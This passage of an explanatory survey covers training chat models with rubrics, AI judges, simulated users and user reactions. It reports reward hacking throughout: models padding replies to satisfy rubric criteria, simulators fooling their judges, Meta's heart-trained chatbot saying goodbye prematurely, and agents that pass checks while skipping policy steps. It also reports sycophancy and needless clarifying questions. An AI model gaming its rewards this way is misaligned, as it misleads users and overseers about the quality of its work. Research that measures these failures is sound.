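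The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled replies, and measured how much less probable those replies were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

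### Meeting the criteria with a worse reply

Even a perfectly accurate judge would score only what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% of prompts when it judged without the rubric.

On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model's replies 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (by 1.10) and conciseness (by 2.91). The replies had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Much the same happened when Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for persuasiveness.

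The likely reason is that listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong with it. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

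This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train on rubrics with a different balance. Gunjal and colleagues' result with pitfall criteria suggests that adding negative criteria may not be enough if a model writes them before seeing the mistakes that come up in training.

### Adding criteria during training

Several methods change the rubric so that the model has less time to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead finds and repairs faults in rubrics before training begins.

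In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) started with one criterion and added others one at a time. To decide when to add them, they first trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. For creative writing, they therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion counted for half of the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half.

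The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, which compared replies in pairs. With eight replies to a prompt, each reply's reward on a criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat. A story that beat five of them got 5/7, or 0.71. Pairwise comparisons still produce a winner and a loser as the model improves, whereas scores on a fixed scale can all approach the maximum, leaving nothing to learn from.

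Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of replies and preferred the trained four-billion-parameter model to the original 70.5% of the time. They did not compare it with a model trained on a fixed rubric, so that comparison rests on AI judges. On FictionBench, a creative writing test, the results against the original model were as follows:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% |
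| Fixed rubric with random criteria dropped | 65.7% |
| Criteria added over time, separate scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
| Criteria added over time, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement in fiction came from comparing replies in pairs, and adding criteria over time helped only when combined with those comparisons. On HealthBench, adding criteria mattered more than comparing pairs. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% when the judge scored replies separately and 8.3% with a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues think a judge can mark health replies one at a time because the criteria are concrete, whereas it is easier to say which of two stories has the clearer plot than to grade either alone.

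The order of the criteria seems to matter little. The researchers did not arrange them from easy to hard, and three random orders produced FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. The benefit probably comes from changing the target before the model has learned to exploit it.

In the health experiment, rubrics written for each conversation improved the score by 13.5%, and using the same 13 general criteria for every conversation did slightly better. Gunjal and colleagues had found general criteria inadequate, but they used only four and applied them all from the start.

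### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Judges and rubrics can also both favor the way language models write. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from published academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement. When these models judged the two versions without a rubric, they preferred the AI-written section between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. The AI version scored higher every time under rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped design.

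The rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should convey. The AI versions scored well by restating material from the whole paper, while the experts lost points for details they had left out on purpose. This is the same bias towards inclusion that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine.

Li and colleagues used the experts' text to correct it. They started with a prompt telling a model to write rubrics. After each round, another model was shown where the rubrics had ranked AI writing above expert writing, and it revised the prompt to raise the experts' scores relative to the AI's. After a few rounds, the average score of the experts' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and that of the AI sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selectiveness and concision more than coverage. Training can then alternate between improving the writing model with these rubrics and learning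 new rubrics that distinguish its latest work from the experts'. The researchers report large gains over standard training for academic papers, stories and Wikipedia articles.

The scores come from only five papers, which the researchers did not use to learn the rubrics. The method also assumes that the expert's version is always better, so a rubric could succeed by detecting signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality. Li and colleagues told the revising model not to rely on "superficial tells", but that instruction is weak protection when the score rewards any difference. A better test would be to have readers compare the versions without knowing which is which.

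## Practice conversations with simulated users

Scoring single replies makes it hard to reward a good clarifying question. Developers could score the whole conversation, as NJFun's designers did, but training a language model this way takes far more conversations than real users can easily provide. Since 2025, several groups have therefore trained assistants with user simulators, which are now usually language models prompted to play a person with a particular goal.

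### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, describe a method from Stanford and Microsoft for training an assistant to take later turns into account. For each candidate reply, the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation several times, for a few turns each. The candidate's score is the average, over these continuations, of

R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

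Task success depends on the final product, for example whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes each token that the user has to read or write by λ. An AI judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining program also simulated continuations, but before every message, while CollabLLM needs them only during training.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say whether to keep punctuation or common words such as "the". The assistant can guess and write the function, or ask. Suppose also that a quarter of programmers want the version it would guess, and that λ is 0.0002.

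| Reply | When scored | Task success | Tokens | Engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function | At once | 0.25 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Asks a question | At once | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Writes the function | At the end | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Asks a question | At the end | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.15 |

If the two replies are scored immediately, the question scores lower than the function because it doesn't complete any of the task. By the end of the conversation, the question scores much higher, because some simulated programmers who got the function immediately needed a lot of text to get its wrong guesses fixed, and others never noticed them. The developer can use the final scores as rewards for PPO, or pair the two replies for DPO, with the question as the preferred reply.

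Wu and colleagues report a real case much like this one. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the reply that wrote the function, though it removed common words without asking and turned out to be wrong. The reply that asked a question scored much higher when the scoring looked two or three turns ahead.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The table compares one trained version with the original model, with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions.

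| Measure in simulation | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of documents to the intended article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement while writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over prompting. This is a relative figure, and in mathematics the gain was about eight more correct answers out of 200. The engagement score rose much more, but the training reward also included an AI judge's rating of engagement. A comparison on document writing is better evidence for the method itself. In it, rewards that accounted for later turns produced better results than rewards for the immediate reply.

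The trained model also asked more questions than it needed to. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10% before training. On ambiguous questions, the rate rose from 16% to 53%.

In the study with real people, 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each used one of the three assistants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and that people finished 10.4% faster with it than with the original model and 15.6% faster than with the prompted one. One person complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the prompted version kept repeating its questions. The study was fairly small, with roughly 67 people per assistant, but it shows that practice with a simulated user can produce an assistant that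 real people prefer.

### Checking the final state of a database

Success is easier to measure in customer service than in writing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records with software tools, and must follow a written company policy. Each task specifies how the database should look at the end.

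In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy allows only a return or an exchange. She prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent should return the bottle to her credit card, make no other change, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is

r = r(database) × r(information)

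where each factor is 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. A refund to the wrong card earns 0 however polite the conversation was, while the wording and the order of the questions make no difference. The check works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so the designers ran every retail task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that turned out to be ambiguous.

An agent can still earn the full reward while serving the customer badly. Yao and colleagues point out that it might process the return without asking for confirmation, which breaks the policy. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that a check of the final state does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

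In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this check to train agents at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 2,000 example conversations. The models then practiced the 165 tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, making eight attempts at a task in each round of training. The researchers removed the information requirement because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. With this simpler reward, an agent could get full marks for returning Mei Davis's bottle without telling her what she would save.

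The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, completed 67.3% of retail tasks and 45.4% of airline tasks on τ²-bench, a revised version of the test. These scores matched or beat those of some much larger open models of the time. As in DeepSeek-R1's training, a simple check worked after the model had learned the basics from examples.

### When to ask and when to pay

A check of the final state doesn't show an agent which question would have saved a failed booking. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded the questions themselves. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to create about 25,000 conversations in which a request is ambiguous at some point, such as a restaurant booking with several possible matches. They rewarded the agent for writing its reasoning and question in the right format and for asking a question that an AI judge considered relevant, clear and specific, but not for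 completing the task.

Even so, a seven-billion-parameter model went from completing 25.6% of simulated tasks to 46.2%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A well-chosen question seems to have saved more turns than it added. But DPO did almost as well, at 45.7%, using pairs in which the same task succeeded with a question and failed without one. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the examples of useful questions, not from this particular reward.

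Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward penalized needless questions, so a model could learn to ask too many. They also tested on the same set of tasks they had used to build the training conversations. CollabLLM's per-token penalty discourages extra questions somewhat, but evidently not enough.

Companies also care what a satisfied customer costs them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained agents at Meituan to handle complaints about food deliveries, where an easy way to please someone is to hand out a voucher. The reward for each turn was

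satisfaction at the end + quality of this turn − λ · (1 if the agent gives a voucher)

The simulated customer supplied the satisfaction score. An AI judge marked each turn 0, 0.5 or 1 on principles such as empathy and following company rules. The researchers wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations, so the training program raised λ when the rate was too high and lowered it when there was room to spare. Results for the more difficult customers were as follows:

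| Model | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning on examples | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning | 3.05 | 27.5% |

Customers were happier with fewer vouchers, so generosity did not explain their satisfaction. In tests on a smaller model, removing the penalty raised the voucher rate from 30.8% to 38.8% without improving satisfaction. A fixed penalty cut the rate to 24.6% but slightly lowered satisfaction. However, all of these satisfaction scores came from simulated customers of the kind the agent had trained to please.

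### Giving each turn its own credit

CollabLLM simulates what follows each reply so that turns don't all get the same credit, but the extra conversations take a lot of compute. Rewarding sensible steps along the way takes less compute.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent on airline tasks with rewards for individual tool calls. The agent earned 1.0 for a call on the list of correct actions, 0.3 for looking up information and 0.1 for other changes to the database. With these rewards, a model with 30 billion parameters fell from completing 58% of tasks to 54%. With a reward only at the end, it reached 68%.

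Lookups were as common in failed conversations as in successful ones, so rewarding them did not help distinguish the two during training. In failed conversations, the penalty for failing also outweighed the small reward, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed. The researchers then set each reward according to how strongly that kind of step correlated with success. Lookups now received no reward, and changes outside the correct list received a penalty of 0.1.

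This raised the result to 69.5%, a lead of only three conversations out of 200 over the end-only reward. Modecrua and colleagues also attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap between the end-only reward and their original step rewards to a different learning rate. Their results are a useful warning about setting rewards by intuition, but weak evidence that better step rewards outperform a simple pass-or-fail reward.

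Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, looked ahead more cheaply than a full simulation would allow. They trained characters in an online game to keep players talking. At each turn, the immediate reward was one minus the probability that the simulated player would leave. A tree that explored eight replies at every turn for ten turns would have 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, endings. Their method follows only two branches per turn when looking ahead, and looks a shorter distance as the conversation goes on:

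turns ahead = round(2 · ln(10 − i + 1))

This gives five turns at turn i = 1 and one at turn 9. Each reply's score is 0.3 times its immediate reward plus 0.7 times the average reward at the ends of its branches. A whole tree requires about 950 simulated exchanges.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found a way to compare turns without extra simulation. They studied customers who leave things out by hiding 40% of the customer's sentences from the agent. On booking tasks, this cut the success rate of a trained four-billion-parameter agent from 85.5% to 74.6%. Training with sentences hidden raised it only to 74.8%. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a gap, but changed success by less than two points. The agents were often wrong about which details they were missing.

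In the researchers' method, the agent writes a hidden note before each action, recording what it knows, what is missing and how its last tool call turned out. Turns from different attempts at a task count as the same situation if the main entries in their notes match. Suppose three attempts at a restaurant booking all reach a point where the agent knows the area and the party size but not the date. In one attempt, the agent asks for the date and completes the booking three turns later. In the other two, it repeats a failed search and never finishes. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the outcomes are worth 0.86, 0 and 0, an average of 0.29. Asking therefore gets positive credit and searching again gets negative credit, in addition to the usual credit for the whole conversation.

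With 40% of sentences missing, the new method raised success from 72.0% to 76.8% for a two-billion-parameter model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a four-billion-parameter model. The evidence that the method itself caused these gains is not strong, because three runs of a single setup had differed by as much as 6.1 points. The new method also started from a model fine-tuned on 33 example conversations, while the ordinary method did not.

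### How simulated users differ from real ones

Hiding sentences makes a simulated customer less informative, but the customer still behaves like a language model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes prompted simulators as cooperative, predictable and well organized. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

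Simulated users also give in too easily. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them in 220 conversations where the agent used tricks such as false urgency. On a scale where lower numbers mean more resistance, Qwen3-32B scored 66.4 when it answered directly and 12.3 when it reasoned first. They then trained a version to reason from the user's point of view, with rewards for staying in character and for spotting and countering traps. It scored 4.5, so most of the improvement came from letting the model reason before answering. An agent that practices with a gullible simulated user may learn tactics that fail with real people, as the bargaining program did.

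### Whether the gains survive with real people

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant with the same rewards and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real users had typed in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Two AI judges scored each conversation as a whole.

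The researchers then had 283 people write documents while comparing two assistants side by side for at least five turns.

| Test | Original assistant | Trained with the prompted user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the prompted user (0 to 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned user (0 to 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Win rate against the original, judged by people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

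Practice with the prompted user raised the assistant's simulated score by 20 points, but people liked the assistant no better than the original. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did well with people and with both simulators. A larger model as the prompted user brought no significant improvement, while a larger fine-tuned user did help. In an automated test on real users' requests, the fine-tuned user's advantage was greatest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on working out what someone wants.

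CollabLLM also trained with a prompted simulator, and people did prefer the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues modeled their study on CollabLLM, but they used a smaller assistant, a different reward and side-by-side choices instead of ratings. Any of these could explain why the results differ. A prompted simulator may be good enough in some cases, but a rising score in simulation is poor evidence that it is.

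Fine-tuning the simulated user on real conversations doesn't guarantee success either. Peng and colleagues built their simulated player from the chats of real players, and its conversations roughly matched theirs in length. They rewarded the model for keeping the player talking. In simulation, their tree method made conversations 27% longer than the ordinary method did, but when five experts talked with the models, the difference was only 8%. Longer conversations were again not more enjoyable. The experts rated the tree-trained model 2.77 out of 4 for engagement, compared with 2.79 for the model that had only imitated examples.

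### Rewards for realistic users

Simulators can themselves learn from rewards. One option is to reward a simulated reply for resembling what the person really wrote, but the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. An AI judge sees someone's earlier messages, their real reply and a simulated one. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

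r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, where the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers added this cap because in early runs the simulator had learned to seem more human than the actual human, which suggested it was exploiting the judge.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. In chats with AI assistants, people mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a version trained only to imitate real users. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the imitation-only version was already about as convincing as real users in this test, and the reward pushed the simulator slightly above 50%. On Reddit discussions, the rate rose more clearly, from 41% to 50%, but a reward for matching the content of the real reply did equally well.

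A convincing simulator also has to remember what it came for. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that prompted models stick to their task but sound artificial, while models fine-tuned on real users sound natural but often leave out requirements. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026, trained on the reward

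r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the simulator mentions. The last term rewards the simulator for ending the conversation only after it has mentioned every requirement.

Coverage is easy to hack because a simulator can recite the whole task in its opening message. To prevent this, Gul and colleagues gave the simulator only a vague description of the task, while the judge checked coverage against a detailed one. The naturalness reward also discourages reciting. It comes from a detector, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones.

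When the researchers left the detector unchanged, the simulator learned to exploit it too, fooling it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. So they retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They preferred a detector to a prompted AI judge, which they found unreliable at recognizing natural user behavior. The judge in Wang and colleagues' method may have an easier job because it always has a real reply to compare with.

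UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues. A valid conversation had to pass the quality check, cover at least 80% of the requirements, end explicitly and fool at least one of three detectors. The detector criterion is a fairly lenient test of naturalness. Practice with Suh and colleagues' simulator had already produced an assistant that people preferred, so a simulator can be useful for training even when most of its conversations fail this test.

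## Meta's experiments with heart reactions and user replies

A company whose chatbot has millions of users already has real conversations and doesn't need to simulate them, but it has to work out from them whether users were satisfied. In 2025, researchers at Meta tried two kinds of evidence. One was the heart users can attach to a reply, which gives a single bit of information. The other was the user's next message, which can explain exactly what was wrong.

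### Why Meta chose the heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes an experiment with Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users could press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of replies. They could also give a thumbs up or thumbs down.

To compare these signals, the researchers checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the rate of thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. If a user had a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds would make it 51.9%.

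The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on their first day, but not for how much they already liked chatbots. People who enjoy chatting with an AI may well give more hearts and also come back more often. The link between hearts and retention was a sensible reason to try hearts as a reward, but it doesn't show that a chatbot will keep more users if it earns more hearts.

### Predicting a rare reaction

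The researchers trained a classifier, based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Its input was the user's latest message, the reply, and up to ten turns of the conversation. The loss was −log p if the reply had received a heart and −log(1 − p) if it had not, where p is the predicted chance of a heart.

Only about 1 in 1,000 replies received a heart, so a classifier that never predicted one would have been right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the million training examples. This raised the odds of a heart in the training data from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, or 111 times higher, which inflates the classifier's predictions. A predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The classifier should still rank replies in the same order, which is enough for picking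 the best of several.

A heart rates one reply without comparing it to another, and it may reflect an earlier reply or the user's good mood. To measure how much the missing comparison matters, the researchers kept only one reply from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, labeled as a winner or a loser. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But people had produced those labels by comparing two replies, so the labels were much less noisy than hearts.

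In a test on later conversations, the classifier scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, although users gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused.

The classifier was better at comparing whole models. Han and colleagues used it to score the replies of ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. Ten versions are a small sample, and none had been trained directly on hearts, so none could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Even so, this is good evidence that Meta could use the classifier to predict, before releasing an ordinary update, whether it would get more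 hearts.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Paid annotators had supplied the comparisons for helpfulness and safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, subject to a KL penalty. Chai also picked the best of four replies, but did so during live conversations, whereas Meta did so only in training.

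The researchers trained three versions, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to them. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Hearts 0 | Hearts 0.1 | Hearts 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
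| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The larger gain is clear. With the margin of error, the smaller gain could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%, and even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the same person may have sent several.

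Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but the scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a fall of 0.25 points means the helpfulness model would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. For the version with the lower weight, the figure is about 52%. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions trained on hearts.

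The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. It also learned to say goodbye, and the version with the higher weight overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. In reply to one greeting, the chatbot said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

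This happened because people in the training data often gave a heart as they finished a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The classifier learned this connection, and the chatbot then said goodbye in conversations that had barely begun. Rewarding conversation length can have the opposite effect, encouraging a chatbot to keep people talking.

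The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain. If they still earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. The warmer tone more likely accounts for most of the increase, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters most.

### Whether users were better off

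The live test is strong evidence that training on hearts makes people give more of them, but much weaker evidence that people benefited. Han and colleagues don't report whether the users of each version stayed longer, got more accurate answers or solved more of their problems. Even with the most successful version, more than 99.8% of replies received no heart, which could mean anything from mild satisfaction to annoyance.

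The lower helpfulness scores don't prove that users were worse off either. Those scores predict how paid annotators would judge a reply, and annotators may want different things than real users do, as Google's raters did. A lonely user may value a kind reply more than a thorough one. But a chatbot that stops asking unhappy users what is bothering them is a less convincing improvement, even if they react with a heart.

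Meta's researchers became more cautious about such signals in later work on chatbots that play characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) judged that models predicting whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question before it, so the thumbs-up model learned to favor long answers over questions. They also reacted at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, which Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The models could also score well by recognizing the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without judging the quality of the reply.

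The main reward for the character chatbots therefore came from trained annotators' comparisons. Meta used the predicted reactions only to help choose among candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. This limits how much a model can exploit the predicted reactions, because every candidate is a reply that an existing model wrote.

### Turning a correction into a training example

A user who types "I asked for three examples, not ten" gives far more information than one who withholds a heart. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such feedback in WildChat. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of users' messages as retries of a request with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

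Suppose someone asks how to develop a habit of drawing every day, gets general advice, and then asks for numbers to back it up. Jin and colleagues' method turns this into a training example in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes the user's earlier conversations as a *persona*, such as "likes statistics and concrete evidence".
2. The assistant rewrites its original answer using the follow-up message.
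3. A reward model that has read the persona scores both answers. If the rewrite scores lower, the researchers discard the example. They also filter out other examples of poor quality.
4. DPO trains the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original, given the persona and the conversation before the correction.

The prompt in the last step doesn't include the correction, so the assistant learns to give the numbers before this kind of user asks for them. The persona should keep the assistant from giving statistics to everyone.

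Many requests have no useful follow-up. For these, the researchers sampled 64 answers, scored them with the same persona-aware reward model, and used the best and worst as a pair. The table gives the results when the assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, was also given a persona. OpenAI's o3 compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users whose later conversations the researchers kept out of training.

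| Training | Overall win rate | Win rate for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 39.8% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary reward model, no persona | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.9% | 62.5% |
| Reward model with a persona | 52.5% | 62.3% |

Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised the overall win rate by 16 points, and including the feedback added another 7.6. Most of the gain therefore came from training on second attempts that a reward model had approved. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses no information about individual users, training on feedback-guided rewrites gave a score of 35.2%, hardly better than the 34.7% for rewrites made without feedback.

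The filtering mattered even more. In the test with real users' conversations, feedback-guided rewrites improved the assistant by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 points without it. The method therefore still depended heavily on a reward model to select which user feedback to use.

Ten people also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They did not compare those two with the versions trained without feedback, so their votes can't be used to measure what the feedback contributed. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training conversations with Llama's, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The users had never seen Llama's answers, so some of their corrections probably didn't fit them.

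In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution seemed wrong without saying how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### When corrections mislead

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which used chats from WildChat and LMSYS Arena. Their program for finding feedback was unreliable. In conversations they had labeled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

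Praise was a poor guide to quality. Users who praised a reply had often asked for something harmful and were pleased that the chatbot had not refused. In the LMSYS data, some praised a model to encourage it to go further. A chatbot trained to repeat praised replies would learn to comply with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint, either with or without seeing the complaint, and two smaller models trained on the results. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. With the WildChat data, the results were as follows:

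| Test and model | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna-7B | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints improved the models' performance on short questions but hurt it on long ones. This may be because the long questions already contained clear instructions, while the training taught the models to guess at wishes the user had not expressed. Jin and colleagues did better, possibly because they used personas and a stricter filter.

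Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, partly blame the judges. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert errors, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback about the error. The researchers repeated the test with real complaints from chat logs.

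| Model and type of feedback | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which answer was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers, the judge chose the corrected one in only 55% of cases with inserted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints. An AI judge that misses an error is unlikely to give credit for fixing it, so tests that use AI judges, such as WildBench, may undervalue what models learn from users.

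The result for inserted errors is convincing because people who checked the fixes mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts. For real complaints, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model on the feedback, so judges' mistakes may explain only part of the losses that Liu and colleagues found.

Some feedback is valid but applies to only one person. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on this correction without knowing anything about the user might leave cheese out of everyone's pasta. The researchers had a model screen out such cases, and it kept only 48% of the feedback.

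### Learning from the next message by self-distillation

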